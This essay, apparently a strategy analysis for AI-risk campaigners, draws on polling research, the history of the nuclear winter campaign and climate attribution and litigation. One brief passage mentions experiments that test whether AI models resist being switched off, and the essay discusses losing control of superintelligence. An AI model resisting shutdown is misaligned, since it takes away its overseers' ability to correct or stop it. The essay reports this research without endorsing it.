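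The existential headlines made people take the danger somewhat more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. These shifts are small, but because the experiments had a control group, they are better evidence than a MaxDiff ranking that a direct message has some effect.

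If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen. In the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the closest result to a distraction effect, but it narrowly missed significance after correction. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was the largest. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi themselves describe as mixed. They found no consistent distraction, and in every condition people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

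Participants thought existential outcomes were much less likely than immediate ones. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is strange if they had the end of humanity in mind. Perhaps someone who gives job losses an eight on a ten-point scale can't rate extinction much higher. Or perhaps they had no clear picture of the catastrophe. In either case, disbelief looks like a bigger obstacle than indifference, and a more frightening description of the catastrophe won't overcome that disbelief.

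These results come from people who read a few headlines and answered questions immediately afterwards, so they don't rule out distraction in newsrooms, ministries and foundations, where time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

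*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds little support for the political version of the claim that discussing existential risk distracts from present harms. Attention to immediate problems had not fallen while people were discussing existential risk, and in some cases it had grown. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because attention to present harms might have grown even faster without the competition, and there is no way to test that. The result for individuals is more relevant to a campaigner writing a leaflet, and it suggests that mentioning catastrophe won't make readers care less about deepfakes. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

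### Agreement, salience and action

Polls in the United States and Britain show broad concern about AI and support for regulating it. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025) reports that 85% of 1,509 American adults were concerned about losing human oversight in the use of AI. In Britain, according to *UK Compass*, 85% want stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10% have confidence in voluntary industry guidelines. Few political causes poll this well. But agreeing with a statement in a poll, ranking the problem above others (salience) and being willing to do something about it are three different things that are easy to confuse.

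Agreement is the easiest response to get, and it depends heavily on the question. Verasight offered four levels of concern and counted three of them towards the 85%. About 31% of respondents were extremely concerned, 27% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Counting only the first two groups would have given 58%, and counting only the first would have given 31%. The wording is also mild. "Loss of human oversight" could mean a bank letting software refuse a loan, which is far less serious than an AI system that nobody can shut down.

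Claims that concern is falling need the same caution. Some advocates say that public concern about loss of control dropped from 67% to 36% in two years, and they credit the finding to the Seismic Foundation (2025), which surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. But Trippenbach and Scala, who work at Seismic, cite the same survey and describe concern about loss of control as "holding steady", with around 60% of people concerned in various polls. The survey took place in June 2025, so the 67% must come from an earlier one. If the earlier poll asked a different question, covered different countries or counted "somewhat concerned" differently, a gap of that size could appear without anyone changing their mind. The two percentages don't establish a fall unless the polls were comparable, and the description by Seismic's own staff suggests that they weren't.

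People are much more likely to agree that AI is a concern than to treat it as a leading problem. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, even though 57% said they were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

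People also rarely mention AI when asked an open question about what might cause human extinction. In *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), British adults named the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, with no list to choose from. About 9% mentioned AI, roughly as many as mentioned natural disasters. Climate change came first with 58%, then nuclear weapons with 42% and pandemics with 37%. A pollster who asked the same people whether AI extinction worried them would surely have got a far higher number, because the question would have suggested the idea. These surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed the ranking.

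Low salience matters because politicians can safely ignore a view that nobody votes on. When few people pay attention, officials and organised interests settle most of the policy, and in the United States many of the organised interests oppose regulation. This helps to explain how a law can have 85% support and still not pass. The support is still useful because a government that decides to act for its own reasons will meet little public resistance, which may be all a norm needs at the emergence stage.

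Google searches give a rough idea of what raises attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile, and this is one episode. But it is a reason not to dismiss victims because of the donation experiments, since a named victim may draw people's attention even while doing little to increase what they then give.

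Willingness to act is the hardest of the three to measure, because most people who tell a pollster they will write to their representative don't do it. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects, Social Change Lab called the difference between concern and participation a "mobilization gap". Its trial therefore included a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter of participants signed. This is a better measure than stated intention, although signing a petition at the end of a survey takes only about ten seconds. Hoes and Gilardi also offered participants a petition in some of their work, but their article focuses on beliefs and doesn't report who signed.

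A theme can have one of the three without the others. Jobs topped the American message test, but in focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter. They tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. A message about children may bring in more campaigners than one about jobs, even if fewer people choose it as the most compelling, because parents angry with a chatbot company have someone to complain about.

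A more general reason to be wary of these rankings is that they measure average appeal, while a movement in its early years depends on a small number of very committed people. If a message didn't interest 99% of a city of a million people but persuaded the other 1% to give up their evenings for it, it would come last in any MaxDiff test and still produce 10,000 activists. Trippenbach and colleagues concede something close to this in a footnote, which says that people in the AI safety movement were themselves moved by early warnings of mortal danger. They think such people are unusual, and they may be right, but a campaign can achieve a lot with unusual people.

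Some organisers have found that the popular themes recruit badly. One tried to attract people to protests with issues other than extinction, and got a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share the protesters' material. By the organiser's account, nobody responded. The organiser concluded that the protest group should put the threat of extinction first in everything it did. This is only an anecdote, and the artists may have disliked the material for some other reason, but it suggests that a theme people care about won't bring them to a group whose real concern is something else.

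A survey by JUST Capital, an American non-profit, gives some support for speaking directly about catastrophic risk to people who are already sympathetic. Among Americans who favoured a pause in AI development, 20% most wanted it to address safety, the risk of losing control or AI causing harm. Another 21% chose data privacy and security, and 16% chose accuracy. "AI causing harm" is a broad phrase, so the 20% can't all be counted as fearing catastrophe, but supporters of a pause chose this category about as often as data privacy and security. Among the public at large, 40% said that losing American technological or military dominance would be a major problem if development paused, and 33% said the same of more competition from Chinese models. A campaign for a pause has to answer those worries whichever harm it emphasises.

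## Campaigning on a catastrophe known only from models: nuclear winter

In the autumn of 1983, five American scientists reported that smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky and freeze farmland across much of the world. They called this a nuclear winter. Nobody had ever seen one, and the evidence came from computer models. One of the five, the astronomer Carl Sagan, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to give up nearly all their nuclear weapons because of this risk. The nuclear winter campaign is the closest precedent for one about AI catastrophe, and four decades have passed in which to observe its results.

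### From burning cities to failed harvests

Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a review for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, break the process into a chain of causes. With the harvest added at the end, it runs roughly like this:

1. Nuclear explosions over cities start fires. Heat from the fireball ignites whatever will burn, and the blast ruptures gas lines.
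2. If the wind is light and there is plenty of fuel, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which air rushes in from every side and rises in one hot column.
3. The column carries soot upwards. Rain washes some of it out. Sunlight heats the rest, which makes it rise further.
4. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, can stay there for years and spread around the world.
5. The soot absorbs sunlight on its way to the ground. The land cools quickly, and less rain falls.
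6. Crops fail, even in countries that had nothing to do with the war.

The idea of nuclear winter came from studying Mars, where the American spacecraft Mariner 9 arrived in late 1971 during a planet-wide dust storm. Sagan's (1983) *Nuclear Winter*, an article in the American Sunday magazine Parade, describes how he and his colleagues measured the dust warming the upper air and cooling the surface. They then did the same calculation for volcanic dust on Earth, and their results, usually a cooling of a fraction of a degree, agreed with measurements.

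According to Physics Today in 1985, a few weapons studies in the 1960s had mentioned in general terms that smoke might affect the climate, but nobody quantified the effect until 1982. That year, Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much sunlight the smoke would block if a war burned a million square kilometres of forest. They suggested that burning cities might produce even more smoke.

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, known by their initials, TTAPS, estimated what this would do to temperatures by modelling several dozen imaginary wars. Their baseline was a war of 5,000 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), with a fifth of the explosive power used on cities and industry. The two superpowers then had more than 13,000 megatons between them. In their Science paper, *Nuclear winter*, many simulated wars of several thousand megatons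 cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to as low as −15°C to −25°C. Sagan told Parade's readers that in the baseline case the land would stay below freezing for months, even after a summer war.

Most surprisingly, TTAPS calculated that even a small war could bring months of freezing weather if 100 megatons, less than 1% of the world's arsenals, fell on large cities. Sagan said the cold and dark would be almost as severe as in the baseline case.

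### A magazine, a conference and a film

Parade printed Sagan's article on nuclear winter on 30 October 1983. The next day, Halloween, he told scientists and reporters at a conference in Washington that he wished he were telling "only a ghost story", according to Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. Science did not publish the scientific paper until 23 December, so the public heard about nuclear winter almost eight weeks before most scientists could check the calculation.

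The organisers were also lucky with the news. American troops had just invaded Grenada, which at first looked likely to compete for coverage. But the government restricted reporting on the invasion, and reporters soon came home with little to write about. Porter, who worked on the publicity, thought this had helped, according to *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

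Sagan was unusually well placed to publicize the warning, because his television series *Cosmos* had made him one of the best-known scientists alive. He also had a specific demand. In the journal *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) called for cutting arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe, which he put at between 500 and 2,000 warheads. The superpowers had more than 50,000, so even reaching the upper figure meant scrapping about 96% of them.

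The Soviet scientists Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran the first simulations of nuclear winter with a general circulation model, which represents the atmosphere in three dimensions, according to Physics Today's *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*. Their involvement made it harder to call nuclear winter an invention of the American peace movement, but it also raised the suspicion that Moscow was using the idea for propaganda. CIA analysts thought so, and the official Soviet position was that science had proved nuclear winter. The political scientist Leon Goure told Congress in 1984 that the only lesson Soviet sources drew from it was that the United States should accept Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no public sign that nuclear winter had affected Soviet strategy or civil defence.

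On 20 November, three weeks after the conference, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched. The film shows firestorms, burns and radiation sickness in an ordinary Midwestern town. Its harms come from blast and fallout rather than a change in the climate. Sagan brought up nuclear winter in the televised discussion that followed.

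Researchers who surveyed people before and after the broadcast found that the film made viewers think about nuclear war more but hardly changed their views on arms control or defence spending. In the terms used for AI polls, it raised salience for a while but barely affected agreement. Many people had expected the film to transform public opinion, and some conservatives had feared that it would. One reason it didn't may be that most Americans already told pollsters they wanted a freeze on nuclear weapons, so few people were left to persuade.

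A film can also matter because of its effect on a single viewer. Ronald Reagan saw *The Day After* before it was broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

### The model is revised

The TTAPS model had an obvious weakness. It represented the atmosphere as a single column of air above a planet with no oceans, and oceans hold so much heat that they slow the cooling of nearby land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, atmospheric scientists in Colorado, published results from a three-dimensional model with oceans. They found much milder cooling, which they called a "nuclear fall". According to Ossoff (2016), they thought the effects would be apocalyptic only in the very worst case.

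The campaign's early critics now had more to use against it. That November, Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in the Wall Street Journal. He opened by quoting Sagan's own Foreign Affairs article, which said that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. A later letter by Seitz, reproduced in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), quotes similar criticism from two scientists. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public he could remember. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity".

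Seitz also objected to the order of publication. In *its not dead its just hibernating* (2016), he called nuclear winter less a hypothesis than a media campaign, because it first appeared in Parade, which did not require peer review. His objection is only partly fair. Sagan wrote that more than 100 scientists in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union had already scrutinised the results, and Science had accepted the paper before he published his Foreign Affairs article. He told Parade's readers that TTAPS might have left something out and that the real effects might be milder. But few readers could have judged how likely that was, and he also told them that the overall conclusion "seems to be agreed upon".

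Carl Sagan's boldest claim was that human extinction was a real possibility. The TTAPS abstract described only a serious threat to human survivors and other species. The difference may have seemed unimportant in 1983, since billions of deaths would be horrifying either way. It became important three years later, when critics could refute the extinction claim and let people assume that the other claims had been refuted too.

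The defenders replied that the first paper had never claimed to be exact. *Climate and Smoke*, a 1990 reappraisal by Turco, Toon and colleagues, described the original figures as first-order estimates, made with average sunlight for the year and with land and ocean treated separately. Malone argued in *Nuclear Winter*, a letter to The Scientist, that a three-year study by 300 scientists from more than 30 countries had resolved the issue in 1985. "Resolved" was too strong, but improved models in the early 1990s still produced average land cooling of 10°C to 20°C, according to Scouras and colleagues.

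A cooling too mild to bring snow in July can still cause a famine. Rice, for example, can fail after a few cold nights at the wrong time. So the revision lowered the estimated cooling much more than it lowered the danger to people who depend on next year's harvest. But "nuclear fall" was a catchy phrase, and it made the consequences sound mild.

Politics affected the critics as well as the campaigners. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, argued that political interests had influenced how much attention scientists gave the subject, some of the models' assumptions, and the criticisms. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that the fiercest opponents worked at Lawrence Livermore, an American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons and stood to gain from Reagan's military build-up. The physicist Edward Teller, its most famous scientist, called Sagan a "propagandizer".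 Teller said that nobody knew enough to tell whether a war would cool the climate, but he did not deny that it might.

Sagan's credibility suffered again in 1991. As the Gulf War began, he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. The wells burned for months and the sky over the Gulf turned black at noon, but little of the smoke reached the stratosphere, and Asia's harvests were safe. Sagan later listed this among his mistakes. The episode didn't disprove nuclear winter, because oil wells scattered across a desert differ from a burning city, but it showed that the third step in the chain, the rise of the smoke, could fail.

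### The science since 2007

Research nearly stopped after the Cold War and resumed in 2007, when the climate scientist Alan Robock, Toon and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan fought with bombs totalling little more than one megaton. Scouras and colleagues report that the simulations produced an average global cooling of 1.25°C, lasting for years, and a tenth less rain. Robock's group also modelled a war between the United States and Russia again, and found a global cooling of 7°C to 8°C.

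This single-digit figure is a fall in the average temperature of the whole planet, including the oceans. Seitz has contrasted it with the −25°C of 1983, but that is a temperature on land far from the sea, so the two figures measure different things. Robock's group pointed out that a global fall of that size would be at least as large as the cooling in the coldest part of the last ice age.

In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, simulated the India-Pakistan war again with the same climate model and found no nuclear winter. In their simulation the fires sent much less soot to high altitudes. Robock, Toon and a colleague objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled a fire unlike those that would burn in a crowded South Asian city. A later Livermore study found a larger effect on the climate than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than Robock's colleagues had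 predicted.

Ross thinks the disagreement follows institutional interests, with university scientists on one side and the weapons laboratories on the other. The pattern is real, but Livermore's result doesn't fit it neatly. The dispute has also narrowed since the 1980s. Most researchers agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world. They disagree about how much would get there, which depends on how much fuel a modern city contains and whether it would burn in a firestorm.

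The highest death tolls come from starvation, the last step of the chain. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and their colleagues estimated how many people would starve. The review *Extinction of the human species* gives their totals as more than 2 billion after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. It also cites the milder Los Alamos result, and concludes that a nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone directly. The starvation totals depend on the weather and on human choices, such as whether countries with spare grain would keep selling it.

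In 2021 Congress asked for an independent assessment, which the National Academies published in 2025. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* sets out four scenarios for future research, using 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Its committee noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than now exist. Some had also assumed that countries would fire their entire arsenals, though the committee thought about half was more likely. The committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate how much any of the four wars would cool the world. It found that each step of the analysis adds to the uncertainty from earlier steps, and it recommended that several teams run the same cases through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do.

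The United Nations has also begun a study, its first of this kind since 1988, according to a UN press release. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, describes a group of 21 experts who will report to the General Assembly in 2027. Ireland and New Zealand proposed the panel. Only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, while the United States abstained and China voted in favour, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. The panel held a consultation at a conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in April 2026, described in Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). In June the Pugwash Conferences, an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, held a workshop in Stockholm on the same subject. The papers are in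 its *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

The panel may repeat an old mistake. Its deputy chair, the atomic bomb survivor Tomonaga, told reporters that the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. Most of the published science doesn't support so strong a conclusion, and he announced it about two years before the report was due. Governments that voted against the study will be able to use his statement against it.

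### Did any of it change policy?

Nuclear winter certainly got the attention of governments. Congress held hearings, ordered the Pentagon to report on the subject in 1985 and then asked for the report again in 1986. It also required the US government to seek joint studies with the Soviet Union. AI campaigners would be pleased with as much. But nearly everyone who took up the finding concluded from it that they had been right all along:

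- Sagan wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons.
- The Pentagon concluded that the danger only strengthened the case for existing policy, which was to prevent nuclear war by deterrence.
- Reagan cited nuclear winter in support of the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan to shoot down missiles.
- The Soviet government cited it against the American idea that a nuclear war could stay limited.
- A writer in The Harvard Crimson argued in 1984 that the United States could still use small battlefield weapons to stop a Soviet invasion of Europe.

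The best evidence that the nuclear winter models had influence comes from Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. In a newspaper interview in February 1985, Reagan recalled that a nineteenth-century volcano had brought snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models made by Russian and American scientists had been "a great stimulus" to act. Toon, Robock and Turco, in Physics Today, also credit both men with recognising the environmental danger.

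Reagan's comment is good evidence that he had heard of nuclear winter and took it seriously, but weaker evidence that the idea changed what he did. He had announced his missile defence plan in March 1983, seven months before the campaign began, and had disliked nuclear weapons for longer. Gorbachev was speaking more than a decade after the event, and statesmen have reasons to remember their decisions as guided by science and conscience. Gorbachev also badly needed to cut military spending because the Soviet economy was failing. These motives, and then the end of the Cold War, would explain most of the arms reductions even if nobody had thought of nuclear winter.

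The size of the cuts also suggests that fear of nuclear winter did not drive them. If it had, the two governments would probably have aimed for something near Sagan's threshold. The treaty they signed in 1991 instead allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads, a combined total six times the top of his range. *Extinction of the human species* gives their current total as about 11,000 warheads, including those in reserve or awaiting dismantlement. The last treaty limiting their strategic arsenals expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, and the UN expects the world's stockpile to start growing again, as the Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *Soğuk Savaş'tan beri bir ilk*.

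Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the idea of nuclear winter significantly affected arms policy. That seems right, although the idea may have strengthened a conviction both leaders already held. It had a clearer effect on countries without nuclear weapons. If a distant war could threaten their harvests, they had a reason to demand a say in arms policy, and the risk of climatic disruption later became one of the arguments for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

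Scouras and colleagues attribute the decline in official interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, but they also cite the impractical remedies, the mixture of science and politics, and the persistent uncertainty. The end of the Cold War had nothing to do with the campaign, but people who ask governments to halt work on superintelligence encounter the other three problems too.

### What AI campaigners don't have

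Sagan and Teller disliked each other, but they agreed that soot absorbs sunlight, which made their argument easier to settle, at least in principle. When Los Alamos scientists and Robock's colleagues modelled the same war and got different results, other scientists could trace the difference to the assumed fuel and the behaviour of the fire. People who disagree about loss of control of AI have no common model to run with different inputs. They disagree about what training does to a system's goals and what it would mean for a much more capable system to have goals, and more computing power would not settle either question.

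Scientists can also test parts of the causal chain behind nuclear winter without a war. The dust storm on Mars and the volcanoes provided early evidence. In 1986, researchers from the Forest Service, NASA and the Defense Department burned 600 acres of forest near Los Angeles and flew aircraft through the smoke to measure how much light it blocked (Science Musings, 1986). AI researchers can run experiments too, such as testing whether a model resists being switched off, and this year's incidents have added evidence from outside the laboratory. But future AI systems may behave quite differently from the ones tested, for better or worse, while the way soot absorbs light will not change.

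Nuclear winter campaigners could also point to Hiroshima. The public had seen photographs of a city after an atomic bomb, and survivors could describe the fire. Nobody had seen a nuclear winter, but the first step towards one had already happened and had killed people. Campaigners only had to persuade the public that something even worse would follow. AI campaigners have to persuade people that AI could kill anyone at all, as well as that it could kill a billion.

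Even these considerable advantages did not produce agreement. In October 2026 Toon was due to lecture at Stanford on what scientists do and don't know about nuclear winter. The announcement, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), says that deaths from blast and burns are relatively easy to compute, but deaths from environmental change are difficult to predict. Campaigners who hope that more research will soon produce a consensus on loss of control will probably wait longer than nuclear scientists have.

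One argument about nuclear winter also applies well to AI. Sagan pointed out that a country which launched a successful first strike might destroy itself with the smoke, even if its enemy never fired back. Researchers later called this self-assured destruction. The argument gave governments a selfish reason for restraint, which is more effective in an arms race than an appeal to conscience. A country that won the race to build a superintelligence and then lost control of it would be in the same position. But the argument would restrain that country's leaders only if they believed that losing control was likely, and they would have no equivalent of the volcano to consider.

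The 1986 revision also suggests that AI campaigners should base their demand on the claim most likely to survive. The claim that a large nuclear war could starve people in countries that took no part has held up for forty years, unlike the claim that 100 megatons would bring almost the same cold as 5,000. Scientists still argue about how many people would starve. An AI campaign can say that developers have not shown they could control a system much more capable than people, which will remain true even if progress slows down. If it instead predicts catastrophe by 2029 and none has happened by the end of that year, its opponents can easily use the failed prediction against it.

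## Making distant harm concrete: what climate advocates tried

Climate change has many victims, but a very long causal chain connects emissions to each of them. Suppose a woman of eighty-five with a weak heart dies during a heatwave in Geneva. For two centuries, people all over the world burned coal, oil and gas. The carbon dioxide mixed in the atmosphere and trapped heat, which made a warm week dangerous enough to kill her. A lawyer for any one polluter could answer that Switzerland had heatwaves before industrial emissions, that the woman might have died that year anyway, and that the client's emissions were a tiny share of the total.

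Three environmental groups tried to counter the last of these replies in a submission summarised in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). They argued that a contribution of any size should count. The judges called the effects of climate change on people "complex and multiple".

Keck and Sikkink's finding about short causal chains suggests that climate change is a poor subject for a campaign, yet it became one of the largest causes in the world. Climate advocates have spent decades trying to make the harm concrete, and AI campaigners can see how each attempt turned out.

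### Bringing the harm closer

Early climate campaigns often showed polar bears and melting ice, which are far from most voters. Many psychologists thought this was a mistake. They blamed inaction on psychological distance, which is how remote a harm seems in time, place, likelihood or social terms. They advised campaigners to talk about floods in people's own towns instead.

Anne van Valkengoed of the University of Groningen and her colleagues reviewed the evidence for the advice to make climate change feel closer. They found that most people didn't think it was distant in the first place. According to Lab Manager, they collected opinion polls, some covering more than 100,000 people in 121 countries, and over half of respondents expected effects soon and in their own area. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) adds that the reviewers found very little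 evidence in 30 studies that making climate change feel closer led people to do more about it. People who watched a video about local damage, for example, had much the same intentions as people who watched one about damage far away.

People who saw the harm as distant were sometimes more supportive of action. The British Psychological Society describes poll respondents who expected climate change to have serious consequences for society but mild ones for themselves. They strongly supported climate policies, particularly if they thought developing countries would suffer. They may have been motivated by a sense of unfairness rather than fear.

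Two experiments in *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* suggest why closeness has mixed effects. People who thought of climate change as near based their judgments more on fear, while people who thought of it as remote based them more on how sceptical they were. Closeness may therefore change people's reasons without changing how many of them are in favour.

The largest test is Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They asked other researchers for their most promising ways to motivate people, chose eleven, and tried them on 59,440 participants in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. Each participant went through one of the eleven exercises or, in the control group, read a passage of literature. The researchers then measured four outcomes:

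| Outcome | How they measured it | Best exercise | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Agreement with four statements, from 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 points higher |
| Support for policies | Agreement with nine policies, from 0 to 100 | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6 points higher |
| Sharing information | Willingness to post a fact on social media | Reading "doom and gloom" about the consequences | 12.1% more sharing |
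| Effort | Up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, each of which paid for a real tree | None | No improvement |

Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, but it reduced tree planting, as did the gloomy message and the letter. Part of the reason may be that these exercises took the longest, and people who had already given several minutes to a survey may have wanted to leave. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five other exercises raised tree planting slightly, although some of the negative effects remained. About half of the control group completed all eight pages, so they had no way to show more effort.

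Gains in belief were small because average belief was already about 86 out of 100. Average support for policies was about 72, which also left little room for improvement. The exercises raised belief most among people who were unsure, whereas the gloomy message reduced policy support among sceptics.

Results also differed between countries, which matters to a campaign for an international norm. The best exercises increased belief and policy support much more in the United States than in the world as a whole. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, a 2026 analysis of three messages about what other people do or approve of, found that the messages had worked well in American samples but gave mixed results across countries. An invitation to work together reduced tree planting. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which tested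 seventeen strategies, is more hopeful and recommends the most effective ones to communicators.

Making the harm feel close might help an AI campaign more than it helped climate campaigns, because far more people are unsure whether AI catastrophe is possible at all. But a climate advocate can show people a flooded street, while an AI campaigner has no past catastrophe to show. The campaigner could instead say that catastrophe may come within a few years, but would then be held to that date. The letter to a child would be easy to copy because it doesn't need a victim. Gloomy messages would probably spread well online, but the tree-planting result suggests that campaigners shouldn't count everyone who shares a message as a recruit.

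### How much likelier did warming make it?

When asked about a particular heatwave, scientists used to say that no single event could be blamed on climate change. With event attribution, they can estimate how much more likely warming made the heatwave, though they can't say that warming caused it in the way that a landmine causes an injury.

The method has four steps:

1. Define the event. For a French heatwave in June 2019, scientists used the highest average temperature over three days, because it reflects the danger to health better than a single afternoon's maximum does.
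2. Estimate the chance of such an event in today's climate, from weather records and climate models. Call this p₁.
3. Estimate its chance in a climate without human influence, which exists only in models. Call this p₀.
4. Divide p₁ by p₀.

Carbon Brief's *Q&A* describes the first successful attempt, a study of the 2003 European heatwave. The researchers ran a climate model with and without human influence and counted how often the summer was more than 1.6°C hotter than average. They concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a summer.

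The Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* plots the hottest day of each year at London's Heathrow airport against global warming and fits a straight line. From that trend, Significance (2025), the society's magazine, estimates that the chance of a day above 35°C rose from 4.5% in 1975 to 41.5% in 2025, or from about once in 22 years to about two years in five. Such a day is now roughly nine times as likely (41.5 ÷ 4.5), and about 89% of today's risk comes from the change since 1975 (1 − 4.5/41.5).

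This example leaves out the third step. It compares 2025 with 1975, when people had already warmed the planet somewhat. A line through temperature records also can't show what caused the warming, so scientists need the models for that.

The answers can be imprecise. For the 2019 heatwave, BBC News' *Climate change* reported that warming had made it at least five times more likely, and that the true figure could be 100 times or more, but the scientists were confident only of the lower number. World Weather Attribution, the group that did the study, says that in some cases it can't give a number at all. Attribution scientists also sometimes find that climate change wasn't to blame. The United Nations had blamed it for a drought that brought southern Madagascar close to famine, but researchers concluded that the cause was natural variation in the weather. Because these scientists are willing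 to report such findings, people have more reason to believe them when they do blame climate change.

Speed also matters. World Weather Attribution aims to provide evidence while the public and the media are still discussing the causes of a disaster, according to its ten-year review (2024). It did this in June 2026, during a heatwave that killed dozens of people in western Europe. Before the heatwave ended, the group reported that it would have been "virtually impossible" without human-caused warming (Abnett, Reuters).

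Even a precise estimate of how much climate change raised the odds of a disaster doesn't show which people died because of it. The Royal Statistical Society quotes a news report that climate change doubled the likelihood of a 2015 French heatwave that killed more than 3,000 people. If so, over a long period, half of such heatwaves would not have happened without warming, but nobody could tell which half, or which of the 3,000 people would otherwise have lived.

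AI campaigners could copy the way this work is organised more easily than its calculations. A group of independent experts could publish its method in advance, investigate each serious AI incident within days, and say so when AI had little to do with it. The calculation requires damage that has already occurred and an estimate of how often such damage would occur without the suspected cause. Investigators could get both for some cyberattacks by checking how often attackers succeeded before they had AI agents. For a catastrophe, they have no record of past events, and for weapons they also lack a good estimate of how often a group would have succeeded without AI.

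For loss of control, p₀ is zero, because nobody can lose control of an AI system in a world without AI. If such a disaster happened, attributing it to AI would therefore be trivial. People disagree about p₁, the chance that it happens at all. For weather events, attribution scientists estimate p₁ from decades of weather records and well-tested physics, but nothing comparable exists for AI systems that nobody has built yet.

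### Plaintiffs with names

In November 2016, a group of Swiss women asked their government to cut emissions faster, arguing that heatwaves are especially dangerous to older women. The government and the Swiss courts turned them down. In 2020, their association, KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, and four of its members took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. The association had more than 2,000 members, with an average age of 73.

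The four women made excellent witnesses. Ruth Schaub, born in 1931, wore a pacemaker and had collapsed from the heat in her doctor's waiting room. She died before the case ended. Marie-Eve Volkoff Peschon described planning her life around the thermometer from May to September. Bruna Molinari had asthma and chronic lung disease, and her doctor certified that it was "highly probable" that heatwaves caused by climate change had worsened her condition.

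The causal chain still had a gap between one small country's emissions and the harm to one woman's lungs. ENNHRI (2023), a network of European human rights institutions, argued that statistics could fill that gap, so applicants did not need to prove a direct link in each case.

In April 2024 the Court ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life by doing too little about climate change. It also found that Swiss courts had wrongly refused to hear the association. But it rejected the claims of all four women because they failed a test that the judges called "especially high". According to ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, an individual must be intensely exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for personal protection.

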